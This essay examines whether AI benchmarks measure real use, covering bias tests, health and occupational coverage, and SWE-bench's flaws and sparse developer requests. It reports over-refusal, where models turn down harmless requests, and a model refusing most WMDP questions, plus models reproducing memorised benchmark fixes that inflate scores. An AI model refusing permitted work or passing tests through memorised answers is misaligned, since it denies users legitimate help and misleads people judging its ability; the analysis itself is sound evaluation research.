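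Knowledge can also make a model look more biased. In the fairness test from DecodingTrust, a collection of trustworthiness tests, the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 from details such as age, education, race and gender. Its score gets worse the more the share of predicted high earners differs between groups. A model that has learned how unequal American incomes are may therefore score worse than random guessing. Scores on this test correlated more strongly with knowledge than with bias, and models with more knowledge tended to score worse.

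Some safety benchmarks pass the check. Benchmarks of over-refusal measure how often a model turns down harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Their makers built them because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a refusal benchmark. Models that did better on one kind of benchmark tended to do worse on the other, with an average correlation of −0.42, because those that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. OR-Bench, one of the over-refusal benchmarks, fitted its own label much better than it fitted reasoning, knowledge or comprehension, with relabelling results between −0.62 and −0.52.

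Differences in format can't explain that separation, because several of these benchmarks produce both scores using the same kind of question and the same judge. The makers had also specified precisely what would count as a failure. Both scores may reflect the same tendency to refuse, but a developer still needs to see both, because improving one can easily worsen the other.

### From short tests to stories

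Even if bias benchmarks disagree with each other, one of them might still predict bias in ordinary use. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) checked this for the association between gender and occupation, the most common subject of bias tests. Its abstract test gave a model a fragment such as "accountant is" and compared the probabilities of male and female words coming next. The test covered 40 occupations, half held mostly by men and half mostly by women.

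They then had models write longer texts about people in the same occupations: a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do the job, a product designer's profile of an imaginary customer, and a short passage for someone learning English. The team generated at least 30 texts for each task and occupation and used the pronouns to decide whether each was about a man or a woman.

They scored the results in three ways. If m and f are the shares of male and female results for an occupation, *neutrality* is the average absolute value of m − f, and lower is better. *Skew* is the average of m − f with its sign kept, and *stereotype* is the average excess of results that match the occupation's majority gender. A model that always made engineers men and nurses women would get the worst possible score for neutrality and stereotype but zero for skew, because the two halves cancel. A model that wrote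 only about men would get the worst score for neutrality and skew but zero for stereotype. Both models are biased, and the right measure depends on which bias worries the parent or teacher using the model.

The table gives the rank correlation between the abstract test and each task.

| Task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Customer profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
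| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12. On neutrality, the middle-sized version of Llama 2 scored as the least biased of the three sizes in the abstract test. Across the realistic tasks and scores, it came out best in three of nine cases, the rate expected by chance.

Nobody has established that the abstract test predicts performance on the realistic tasks, but these results can't show that the two are unrelated. The study covered nine models, and for two of them, GPT-4 and Mixtral, the team couldn't get the word probabilities that the abstract test needs. With only seven models left, a correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so a moderately useful test could easily have fallen short. The models are also old, and the team did not check that its own tasks were realistic.

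The average correlations between the realistic tasks were also only 0.04 to 0.18. If a model's bias in bedtime stories is almost unrelated to its bias in English exercises, no single test could predict both well. Lum and colleagues conclude that someone who cares about a particular use should test that use.

*Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (Jin, Kang and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison with BBQ itself by turning its items into story openings. In one, a man and a woman have both dropped out of graduate school. One of them plans to marry and adopt children, and the other has a job offer from an uncle. The model continues the story without being told who is who, and GPT-4 checks whether the continuation gives the family plans to the woman. Each story runs twice with the characters in a different order, so that a model that assigns roles by order of appearance doesn't count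 as biased.

All ten models leaned towards the stereotype in both English and Korean. Their bias scores in the stories did not rise with their bias scores on BBQ's ambiguous questions, and in Korean there was a slight negative correlation. Within a family, the more capable models tended to look less biased on the multiple-choice questions and more biased in the stories. Better reading may improve BBQ scores without removing the stereotypes, which would explain this pattern, but ten models are too few to establish this.

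### The case for crude tests

People who defend abstract benchmarks can accept nearly all of this. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), Moritz Hardt himself lists the main complaints, including gaming and poor transfer to the real world. In a Quanta Magazine interview, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He thinks they are fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied how they drove progress anyway.

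Two benchmarks can rank models in the same order even when the models' scores differ between them. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where Hardt has his research group, describes evidence of this from image recognition. Popular models ranked in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a small set of labelled pictures, as on the much larger ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of messy material from the web that is similar to ImageNet in size but otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, they got the same ranking as on ImageNet. Absolute accuracies differed between the datasets.

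A crude test can therefore be useful if a strong general factor drives performance. A company choosing between a tiny model and a leading one to handle its tenants' letters could probably pick the right one by testing both on school maths problems, even though the problems are unrelated to the letters. Unlike a trial with real tenants, the maths test is cheap, anyone can repeat it, and every model gets the same questions.

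The argument is weaker for the choices that buyers usually face. Correlations across models of very different sizes mostly show that strong models beat weak ones. A buyer choosing between three leading models needs to know about small differences, and the general factor helps much less with those. Crude tests also stop distinguishing the leading models once they all score near the top. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* gives the example of RealToxicityPrompts, a test for offensive text. By 2023 it could no longer separate several versions of GPT, but researchers still used it widely after 2024.

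General ability is a particularly poor guide to safety. In the study by Desai and colleagues, models that did well on capability benchmarks tended to do badly on benchmarks for privacy and unsafe behaviour. One of these safety benchmarks, WMDP, asks multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, so knowing more science makes a model look more dangerous. A model can also look safe on WMDP by refusing to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 questions, and the team counted each refusal as a wrong answer.

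Language models also differ from the image models in Hardt's examples because their developers train them on different and often undisclosed material. Some will have had far more training on a given kind of question than others. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) finds that models rank differently on GSM8K and MathQA, another set of maths problems. The rankings became much more alike after every model was trained on each task by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards. So two benchmarks can disagree even though both measure mathematical ability, because the models have had unequal training for them. The rankings after the extra training are useful to a researcher comparing training methods, but the original rankings may be more relevant to someone who will use a model as sold, without that training.

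### Evidence for developers and evidence for regulators

Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford computer scientist and co-author of the study of 56 benchmarks, argues in *Compass and certificate* that critics and defenders of benchmarks are often talking about different uses of the same score. Koyejo compares a score to a compass when developers use it to see whether a model is improving, and to a certificate when someone outside the company uses it to decide whether a system is good enough to release.

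A benchmark used as a compass only needs to rank models correctly. Koyejo gives the example of a retest of ImageNet models on newly collected pictures, where accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points but the ranking hardly changed. A developer choosing between two versions of a model could have relied on the old test, but a regulator who had set a minimum accuracy could have approved models that fell well short of it on the new pictures. But Koyejo notes that training aimed at a test can distort rankings as well as scores.

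A regulator's mistake also harms different people than a developer's. A developer who misreads a score may waste a training run. If a regulator lets through a system that isn't ready, it can harm people who had no say in the test. A company that doubts a benchmark can run a pilot before committing itself. A regulator often has to decide in advance, using public evidence, while developers work to pass whatever test is in the rules. Regulators therefore need evidence that a score predicts how a system behaves where people use it, and Koyejo thinks nobody yet knows how to produce most of that evidence for open-ended systems.

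Agreement between benchmarks doesn't show that they measure what people ask for. Suppose three companies build tests of letter writing for tenants. All three write out each request in full and grade the letters with a language model that scores short, polite ones higher. The tests might rank models almost identically, but none includes a tenant who pastes in a long draft and types "make this shorter", and none records whether the landlord booked a repair. The missing requests could affect the rankings, since rankings of coding models can change when the requests look more like those of real users. Even a correct ranking doesn't show that the best model is good enough, because every model's letters might leave out the dates a tenant needs. To find gaps that several benchmarks share, testers have to compare the test items with what people ask for.

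## Whether test questions cover what people ask for

Testers check a benchmark's content validity in three steps. First, they define the field of use, which is the full range of requests they want the benchmark to represent. Then they sort the benchmark's items and a sample of real requests into the same categories. Finally, they compare each category's share of the two sets. If repairs make up 40 percent of tenants' requests but only 2 percent of the items, a model could fail every item about repairs and lose only two percentage points.

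Which uses a benchmark should represent is partly its designers' choice. *JobBench*, a test of AI agents on professional work, starts from what people in a job want automated. Its website contrasts this with GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark built around work that is economically valuable to automate. An investigative reporter might most want help cross-checking documents and interviews, regardless of how much that work is worth to the newspaper. A set of test questions could therefore be representative of the work people want automated but not of the work that is economically valuable to automate, or the reverse.

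Sorting requests into a benchmark's existing categories can also hide gaps in the benchmark, if every request is put under the nearest heading. *Uses of generative AI by non-clinician staff at an academic medical center* sorted 30,503 chat threads using the task list of MedHELM, a medical benchmark. The list had no entry for coding or technical support, so the paper proposed adding both. About seven in eight of the threads came from frequent users, so thread counts mostly reflect what those users wanted.

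### Six health benchmarks

In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of check on 18,707 consumer health queries from six public benchmarks. Two contain short search questions, one contains posts from a medical forum, and two contain prompts built from Fitbit data on sleep and exercise. The sixth is HealthBench, an OpenAI test that includes simulated conversations.

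The team labelled each query on 16 fields, including the patient's age, the medical topic, the asker's aim and how serious the situation seemed. Chronic disease management made up 5.5 percent of the queries, while chronic conditions were the main reason for 39 percent of visits to doctors' offices in a US survey. Laboratory results appeared in 5.2 percent of the queries, and text copied straight from medical records in 0.6 percent. Self-harm and suicidal ideation together made up less than 0.7 percent.

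GPT-5.2 assigned the labels, except for the Fitbit prompts, which the team labelled with fixed rules. To check GPT-5.2's labels, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 label the HealthBench queries too. The two models agreed on 90 percent of the labels, with an average kappa of 0.77. Because both models could make the same mistake, two physicians also reviewed 80 of these queries, half of them chosen because the models had disagreed. The physicians judged about 97 percent of GPT-5.2's labels reasonable.

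That test was fairly easy to pass because the physicians only said whether a label they were shown was acceptable, which is less demanding than choosing one themselves and seeing whether the model agreed. They checked only the labels for topic, aim and risk. All 80 queries they checked came from HealthBench, although 898 of the 981 queries with laboratory results came from the medical forum. The labels are probably good enough to show that a category is rare, but not to support small differences between categories.

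All four researchers work at Apple, which competes with OpenAI and Google, the companies behind several of these benchmarks. They released their labels and their labelling tool, so others can check the counts.

Some of the gaps depend on how the team counted. They report that 89 percent of the queries fit a "standard adult", while 4.6 percent concern people over 65 and 6.4 percent concern children. But the label for that 89 percent is "adult (age unspecified)", so a 75-year-old who asks about the side effects of ibuprofen without giving her age would count as a standard adult. The benchmarks may well neglect older people, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

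The chronic care figure also depends on which benchmarks are pooled. The 3,271 Fitbit prompts make up 17 percent of the total, and the rules labelled all of them as wellness questions. Without them, the share of chronic care rises from 5.5 to 6.7 percent. The share is 8.0 percent in HealthBench and 11.0 percent in the forum posts. For a buyer reading a HealthBench score, HealthBench's own figure is more relevant than the pooled one, because the six benchmarks aren't used as a single test.

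### How the mix changes a score

Suppose model A answers 60 percent of chronic-care questions correctly and 90 percent of all others. (These accuracies are invented, because Rajkomar and colleagues studied the questions and not the models' answers.) If w is the share of chronic-care questions, the model's overall accuracy in percent is

60w + 90(1 − w) = 90 − 30w.

Model A scores about 88 percent when chronic care makes up 5.5 percent of the questions, as it does in the benchmarks. If chronic care is 39 percent of real use, the same model gets about 78 percent of real questions right. The difference comes entirely from the share of chronic care questions.

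The mix of questions can also change which model scores higher. Suppose model B gets 75 percent on chronic care and 88 percent on everything else. If w is the fraction of questions about chronic care, model B's overall accuracy is 88 − 13w percent.

| Share of chronic care | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% (six benchmarks) | 88% | 87% |
| 39% (office visits) | 78% | 83% |

The models tie when 90 − 30w = 88 − 13w, which gives w = 2/17, or about 12 percent. A buyer who expects a smaller share of chronic care should choose A, and one who expects a larger share should choose B. The buyer only needs to know whether the share is above or below 12 percent, not its exact value.

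This calculation works only if developers report accuracy for each category, which they often could. Rajkomar and colleagues write that benchmarks provide "no evaluation evidence" for the neglected categories. That is too strong for chronic care, because the six benchmarks contain 1,037 chronic-care queries, enough to estimate an accuracy of 60 percent to within about 3 percentage points. However, these queries have little effect on a total score. The proposed remedy is modest and sensible. Benchmark makers would publish a profile of their queries, as medical researchers publish a description of the patients in a trial.

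### Clinic visits and chatbot questions

It isn't clear that 39 percent is the right weight, though. Someone with diabetes may see a doctor every few months for blood tests and a new prescription without having any questions for a chatbot. Someone else may ask a chatbot how a medicine works and never book an appointment. Rajkomar and colleagues acknowledge that the clinic figures are only an approximate comparison.

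Records of chatbot use are a better guide. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 health conversations that people worldwide had with Microsoft's chatbot in January 2026, excluding those from business and school accounts. To protect privacy, a program removed personal details and a language model summarised each conversation. A classifier then sorted the conversations by purpose.

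The table sets their results beside the other two sources. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Kind of request | Six benchmarks | US office visits | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| General health information | 29.3% | – | 40.7% |
| Symptoms or new problems | 24.2% | 24% | 10.9% |
| Ongoing conditions | 5.5% | 39% | 8.0% |
| Prevention | 2.7% | 23% | – |
| Fitness and lifestyle | 20.8% | – | 9.0% |
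| Paperwork, insurance and finding care | 2.1% | – | 15.6% |

The share of benchmark questions about chronic care is close to the share in Copilot use. If it were 8.0 percent, as in Copilot use, model A would still score about 88 percent and beat model B. But Copilot's category for conditions includes minor injuries and skin care, so the share for chronic disease could be lower than 8.0 percent.

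The true share could also be much higher than 12 percent. Costa-Gomes and colleagues point out that people may phrase a personal worry as a general question. "What does high cholesterol mean?" could come from a student or from someone who has just opened a test result. If half of the general questions came from people managing a chronic condition, the total share would be about 28 percent, and model B would win by 84 to 81. The Copilot data suggest that 39 percent is too high for this chatbot, but they don't show whether the true share is above or below 12 percent.

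The concern about laboratory results also looks weaker when compared with actual use. In the Copilot data, explaining laboratory or imaging results accounts for 12.8 percent of the symptom category, or about 1.4 percent of all health conversations. Interpreting a test result is the aim of 3.5 percent of the benchmark queries. The 1.4 percent is probably an underestimate, because people may also paste results into conversations about something else. The stronger complaint is that the benchmarks contain little raw text from medical records, which can be harder to interpret than a patient's own summary.

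Help with forms and letters, insurance, and finding care makes up 15.6 percent of the Copilot conversations in the table but 2.1 percent of the benchmark queries. This large gap is not among the four problems Rajkomar and colleagues emphasise. Requests for help with paperwork peak during working hours, so some may come from health workers using personal accounts, and Rajkomar and colleagues excluded professionals' queries. But patients also have to fill in forms and deal with insurers, and a medical-knowledge score is weak evidence of whether a chatbot can help with that.

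One month of Copilot use doesn't represent how people use all chatbots. The researchers work for Microsoft. Only about 22 percent of the conversations came from the United States, so the comparison with American clinics is rough. The mix of questions also varies with device and time of day. Questions about symptoms and emotional health become more common in the evening and at night, when most clinics are closed. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, covers a different product with different users. A developer should base the weights on use of the product it plans to release, or of the closest existing one.

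*Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, a review of 137 studies, found that 40.1 percent were about surgery, 9.5 percent about primary care and 5.1 percent about psychiatry. Surgery probably makes up a smaller share of the health questions people ask chatbots.

### Rare requests that can do the most harm

Even a benchmark with exactly the same mix of queries as real use would be a poor safety test. Of the 18,707 benchmark queries, 73 (about 0.4 percent) mention suicidal thoughts. If the share in real use is the same, a 1,000-item benchmark that matched it would contain about four such queries. A model that handles one in ten of these badly would still have about a 66 percent chance (0.9⁴) of handling all four well, so the developer would probably miss the problem.

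The developer would need 29 of these items to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. If the model fails only one time in 100, the developer would need 299. A test that copied real use would need about 75,000 items in total to include 299 on suicidal thoughts.

Frequency is also a poor measure of how much a failure matters. The expected harm from one kind of request is

share of requests × failure rate × harm per failure.

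Suppose general questions make up 40 percent of use and questions about suicidal thoughts make up 0.4 percent, and a model fails equally often on both. If a bad answer to a suicidal person does 1,000 times as much harm on average, the rarer questions account for ten times as much expected harm. The figure of 1,000 is invented, and people will disagree about the right one. But almost nobody would defend a figure of 1, which is what a score uses when it counts every item equally.

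Pollsters have a similar problem when they study a small minority. They interview extra people from that group, report the group's answers separately, and reduce its weight in the national average. Benchmark makers can do the same with dangerous requests. The separate result shows whether the model is safe enough in a crisis, and the weighted average shows how well it does in ordinary use.

Some benchmarks include extra hard cases. Mercor, a company that sells AI training and evaluation data, says in its guide *Benchmarking methodology* that HealthBench Professional contains 525 conversations between clinicians and ChatGPT, about a third of which are deliberate attempts to make the model fail. As with the tests for demeaning text, the failure rate on a set like this is not an estimate of how often the model fails in ordinary use.

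The extra items also have to resemble conversations with a chatbot. In the six health benchmarks, 62 of the 73 queries about suicidal thoughts are forum posts, and only 4 involve more than one turn of conversation. A forum post usually sets out the whole situation at once. A person talking to a chatbot may mention suicidal thoughts only after several messages about sleep or work, and the model then has to notice the change and respond well from then on. Adding 300 more forum posts would give a more precise estimate of how models answer forum posts, but it wouldn't measure how they handle these longer conversations.

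### Coverage of paid work

The gaps look much larger when benchmarks are compared with work across the whole economy. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, published in October 2026, compares 29 benchmarks with O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of 923 occupations and their tasks. A language model matched each benchmark prompt with every O\*NET task it seemed to represent. A task counts as covered if at least five prompts match it, and an occupation counts as covered if at least one of its tasks does.

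By this standard, the benchmarks cover 208 of the 923 occupations and 924 of the 18,797 tasks (about 5 percent). Coverage is best in computing and mathematics, where they cover 29 of 36 occupations, compared with 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners and 9 of 62 in education and libraries. Six of the 22 job families have no covered occupations. Tasks are more likely to be covered in occupations with a larger total wage bill. For example, the benchmarks cover many of the tasks lawyers do but hardly any of those done by legal secretaries or court clerks, even though AI could affect all three occupations to a similar degree.

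Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90 percent of their working hours on tasks with little or no benchmark coverage. This estimate has the same weakness as the comparison with clinic visits, because working hours include tasks that few people ask a chatbot to do, such as laying roof tiles and lifting patients. It shows that these benchmarks cover little of the work done across the whole economy, but not that they miss 90 percent of the work people bring to AI.

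The choice of benchmarks also lowers the estimate of coverage. Mercor included only tests in which a model carries out a task instead of answering questions about it, and left out tests that leading models have nearly solved. It also capped the number of benchmarks in each job family, mainly because there are so many for software and research. Mercor acknowledges that any incomplete list makes coverage look too low, that it can't say by how much, and that the results are provisional.

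However, five prompts is a low threshold for counting a task as covered. One O\*NET task for lawyers is drafting and reviewing wills, deeds, patent applications, mortgages, leases and contracts, and five prompts about contracts would count as covering all of it. Five prompts are also too few to measure performance, since a model that succeeds 60 percent of the time would get all five right about 8 percent of the time.

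Researchers at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab interviewed workers in six occupations and found 79 tasks missing from the O\*NET catalogue, according to EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database* (2026). If workers need help with one of those tasks, a benchmark could leave it out and Mercor's map would not show the gap.

Mercor sells evaluations, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, says in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that every job will need its own agents, so Mercor could sell evaluations for the occupations it lists as untested. That doesn't make the counts wrong, and the selection rules are public, but an independent group might have chosen a different list or a less dramatic way to express the result.

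### Looking for one use

Someone choosing a model for a single purpose can look just for tests of that purpose. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that searches about 70,000 test items from more than 20 collections of benchmarks. The housing company could type in "shortening a tenant's letter to a landlord" and see within seconds whether any of them involve that.

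The search starts with GPT-5 mini writing three sample test questions for the use, in different formats, because a sample question looks more like a benchmark item than a short description of the use does. Another model then converts the samples and the benchmark items into lists of numbers that are closer together when the texts have similar meanings, and the tool picks the items nearest to the samples. Finally, GPT-5 mini removes items that are obviously off topic.

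Ten people who work with language technology rated the results for 71 uses, scoring each item 1 if relevant, 0.5 if partly relevant and 0 if irrelevant. For new uses that practitioners had suggested, such as making charts for research, their average score was 0.70, close to the 0.67 from an automatic judge. For uses that already had a dedicated benchmark, their average was 0.58 and the automatic judge's was 0.88, so the automatic scores can be much too high. The ten raters also agreed only weakly with each other (kappa between 0.10 and 0.29), mostly because they differed on whether items were relevant or only partly relevant.

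Diddee and colleagues then searched for items that test the same skill but differ in one detail. For writing a function in Python, the automatic judge rated 87 percent of the search results as relevant, compared with 35 percent for JavaScript, 29 percent for Java and 10 percent for Go. The differences were smaller for story writing, with 76 percent for fantasy and 52 percent for historical fiction. These are shares of the search results, not of all 70,000 items, and they depend on the automatic judge. But an ordinary keyword search produced the same pattern, so it probably comes from the benchmarks rather than the search method.

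A high coding score may therefore mostly reflect skill in Python, which is fine for a company that writes everything in Python. A company that uses Go would do better to look at the few Go items separately, or write its own, even if Go is rare among the coding requests that chatbots receive.

The tool also did worse on everyday requests. For broad subjects such as law, the automatic judge accepted 89 percent of the results. For specific tasks based on records of real AI use, such as getting tips for winter gardening, it accepted 56 percent. The search may work less well for detailed requests, but Diddee and colleagues also suspect that the benchmarks contain few suitable items.

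Items relevant to a use may still favor different models than a benchmark dedicated to that use. Diddee and colleagues ranked eight models on several dedicated benchmarks and again on the items the tool had found for the same use. Some rankings changed sharply, even after the researchers allowed for the extra noise in smaller sets of items. Models that did best on a multiple-choice quiz about Hinduism could come nearly last on items about Hinduism that asked them to complete a passage.

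Items relevant to the same search can be very different. A search for "solving puzzles" finds one that describes a row of coloured objects on a desk and asks how many of those to the right of the pencil are not gold. The question has a single correct answer and includes all the information needed to find it. In another item, someone who has never done a crossword asks for help with one but doesn't include any of the clues.

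## How people word requests, and how benchmarks word them

The crossword request and the question about coloured objects differ in difficulty as well as wording, so comparing scores on them wouldn't show how much the wording matters. A fair comparison needs the same task worded in different ways and the answers checked by the same method. Programming allows this, because a tester can word a bug-fix request in several ways and run the same tests on the resulting code.

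### How SWE-bench works

SWE-bench, which Carlos Jimenez and colleagues released in 2023, takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. Each task begins with an issue from one of 12 open-source Python projects. An issue is a post that reports a bug or asks for a change. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, explores the code, and produces a set of edits called a patch.

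To get credit, the patch must then pass every test in a set that the model never sees. These tests are short programs from the project itself that run the code and check the results. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, while others check that the patch hasn't broken anything that used to work.

Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair because the issue was too vague or the tests rejected correct fixes. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewing each task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. This made the scoring fairer but also removed the vaguest issues, which may be closer to what people type to a coding assistant.

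SWE-bench Verified became the standard test of coding ability, and OpenAI has since abandoned it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests required unnecessary implementation details. One set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the issue, so a working fix that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for behaviour that wasn't in the issue. For example, one issue describes a single missing result from a maths function, but the tests cover three issues that the developers' patch fixed together.

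OpenAI's other reason was that models had seen the answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce parts of some original fixes from memory. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) found clear evidence of such leaks in more than 65 percent of Verified's tasks for every model they checked.

The leading models now pass almost every task in the benchmark. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* results page puts Claude Opus 5 first with 97.0 percent in September 2026, and the company no longer runs the test on new models. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed". A score of 97.0 percent means 15 failures in 500 tasks, so Claude Opus 5 must have passed at least 67 of the roughly 82 tasks that OpenAI's engineers considered extremely difficult or impossible to pass. It may have remembered the fixes or guessed what the tests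 would check, or the engineers may have judged some tasks too harshly, but the score alone isn't enough to determine which.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a harder benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public tasks. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation after an audit suggested that about 30 percent of Pro's tasks were broken too. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to 8 July 2026. Developers had known about some of the problems for months. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic published SWE-bench scores in 2026 with footnotes about memorisation.

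### What developers type

Researchers can compare these issues with the real requests in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of almost 18,000 sessions between open-source developers and coding agents. The developers opted in by installing a tool that records their sessions. They are early adopters, and about 69 percent of the data comes from Anthropic's Claude Code.

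In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) took an earlier snapshot of 5,851 sessions and looked only at the first request in each, because SWE-bench also gives the model a single message. They kept the 1,589 requests that asked for new code or help with a bug. More than half of these were mostly text that an AI had written or a tool had inserted. Removing them left 718 requests that people had written themselves.

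GPT-5.4 then labelled the information in each request by kind. A bug report can contain up to five kinds, shown here with an invented example from a website where tenants report repairs.

| Kind of information | Example |
|---|---|
| Problem | Sending the repair form without a photo causes a server error. |
| Desired behaviour | The form should accept the report, and the landlord's list should show "No photo". |
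| Steps to reproduce | Log in as a tenant, open "New repair", describe the fault, add no photo and press Send. |
| Environment | Python 3.12 on Ubuntu 24.04 |
| Additional information | A tenant first told us about this on 3 March. |

A developer in a hurry might type only "repair form crashes when there's no photo, fix it", which states the problem but leaves out the other four kinds of information. A request for a new feature can contain three kinds: the feature, the motivation for it, and additional information.

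In 88 percent of the real requests, people gave only the problem or the feature, sometimes with additional information such as a link or a date. Of the tasks in Verified and Pro, 7 percent were worded this way. The biggest differences were in desired behaviour and motivation.

| Information included | Real requests | Benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Desired behaviour (bugs) | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Steps to reproduce (bugs) | 8.9% | 66.9% |
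| Environment (bugs) | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| Motivation (features) | 8.9% | 96.1% |

About 87 percent of the real requests were casual in style and about half were commands, while 94 percent of the benchmark tasks were formal and most consisted of statements.

Requests with little information can still be long. The real requests averaged 1,427 characters, probably because people paste in long error messages, which count as part of the problem. People may also give the agent information outside the initial request. Some developers keep standing instructions in a file for the agent to read, and people can add details in later messages.

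The 88 percent figure covers only requests that people wrote, but agents also work from other texts. Kim and colleagues removed 523 plans that Claude Code had drawn up, along with some other texts. This was right for a study of how people write, but an agent still has to work from such a plan, which is likely to contain more detail than the request behind it. The 630 or so sparse requests make up 88 percent of the 718 that people wrote but only 40 percent of the original 1,589 texts. Some of the removed texts may also have been sparse, so the share among everything agents receive could be higher than 40 percent.

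### One task in several versions

To find out whether sparse wording matters, Kim and colleagues made multiple versions of benchmark tasks, changing only the request and keeping the code and hidden tests the same.

They could only remove information that a task already contained, so they looked for tasks that had every kind of information. They found 302, and got another 101 by adding missing environment details to bug reports. GPT-5.4 sorted the text of each task by kind of information and rewrote it in a casual style, leaving code, error messages and file names unchanged. After a second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, checked the results, 381 families remained, 192 for bugs and 189 for feature requests.

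Seven models then attempted each task three times with the original text and three times with a sparse version. About three-quarters of the sparse versions contained only the problem or feature, and the rest included more information. The table gives the average percentage of tasks each model solved.

| Model | Original | Sparse | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9 | 45.9 | −8.0 |
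| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1 | 43.5 | −6.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7 | 41.6 | −8.0 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1 | 44.0 | −5.1 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4 | 40.7 | −7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1 | 36.7 | −5.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1 | 30.1 | −4.0 |

Every model did worse on the sparse versions, by 6.4 percentage points on average, which means they solved about one-seventh fewer tasks. The drop was 9.1 points for bugs and 3.7 for feature requests. The average probably slightly overstates the drop for real requests, because 12 percent of those contain more information than the sparse versions do. If the models did no worse on those requests, the average drop would be about 5.6 points.

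The evidence that wording changes the ranking is much weaker. The two rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.89, and the main difference is that MiMo V2.5 Pro rises from fourth place to second. Kim and colleagues report that it gained 3.7 points relative to Qwen3.7 Plus, with a 95 percent interval from 0.7 to 7.3. But that figure counts a task as solved only if the model succeeded in at least two of its three attempts. In the plain averages shown in the table, the gain is 1.5 points. The seven models also form 21 pairs, so about one pair would pass a test at the 5 percent level by chance even if wording made no difference to any of them. A better reason for a buyer to prefer MiMo V2.5 Pro is that it cost 6.5 cents per task, compared with 16.1 cents for Qwen3.7 Plus.

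### Which missing details matter

Kim and colleagues next removed one kind of information at a time, using the two DeepSeek and two MiMo models. For bugs, removing the additional information, the environment and the steps to reproduce lowered the success rate by only 1.8 points in total. Also removing the desired behaviour lowered it by another 8.0 points, with losses of 7.1 to 8.9 points across the four models. The result doesn't seem to depend on the order of removal, since including the desired behaviour also helped the DeepSeek models in every other combination tested.

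Removing the motivation from feature requests lowered scores by 3.4 points on average. The motivation is the current problem or limitation. For example, someone who asks for a calendar of repairs might explain that landlords can't see which repairs fall on the same day. This result is less certain because, although DeepSeek V4 Flash's score fell by 7.1 points, the other three models' scores fell by only 1.8 to 2.8 points, and none of those drops was statistically significant. A feature request already says what the software should do, which probably explains why the motivation adds less to it than the desired behaviour adds to a bug report.

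Developers can easily apply this lesson. In the invented bug report, adding "it should accept the report anyway" would probably help more than a careful list of steps and version numbers.

Casual style made little difference by itself. Kim and colleagues compared the original text with a casual version that kept all the information. The average change was 0.0 points for bugs and −1.8 for feature requests, and none of the eight comparisons was statistically significant. These results don't rule out a moderate effect, since the 95 percent interval for DeepSeek V4 Pro on feature requests runs from a loss of 8.8 points to a gain of 3.6.

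*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025), a study outside coding, found that style alone changed scores significantly. Kimberly Truong and colleagues had a language model reword benchmark prompts as different kinds of people might, while keeping the meaning. Some styles consistently produced high or low scores across models and tasks. Kim and colleagues adapted their own style categories from this study but tested only the style most common among developers, so an unusual style could still cause problems. A coding agent can also search the project to work out what a clumsy sentence refers to, which a model answering a quiz question usually can't do. The finding that style hardly matters may therefore apply to little beyond casual requests to coding agents.

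### Would the best models lose as much?

The study tested seven models, none of them among the leading ones. Four score between 67 and 75 percent on Verified in Vals AI's table, compared to 97.0 percent for Claude Opus 5. An August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96.4 percent, but Kim and colleagues used an earlier preview.

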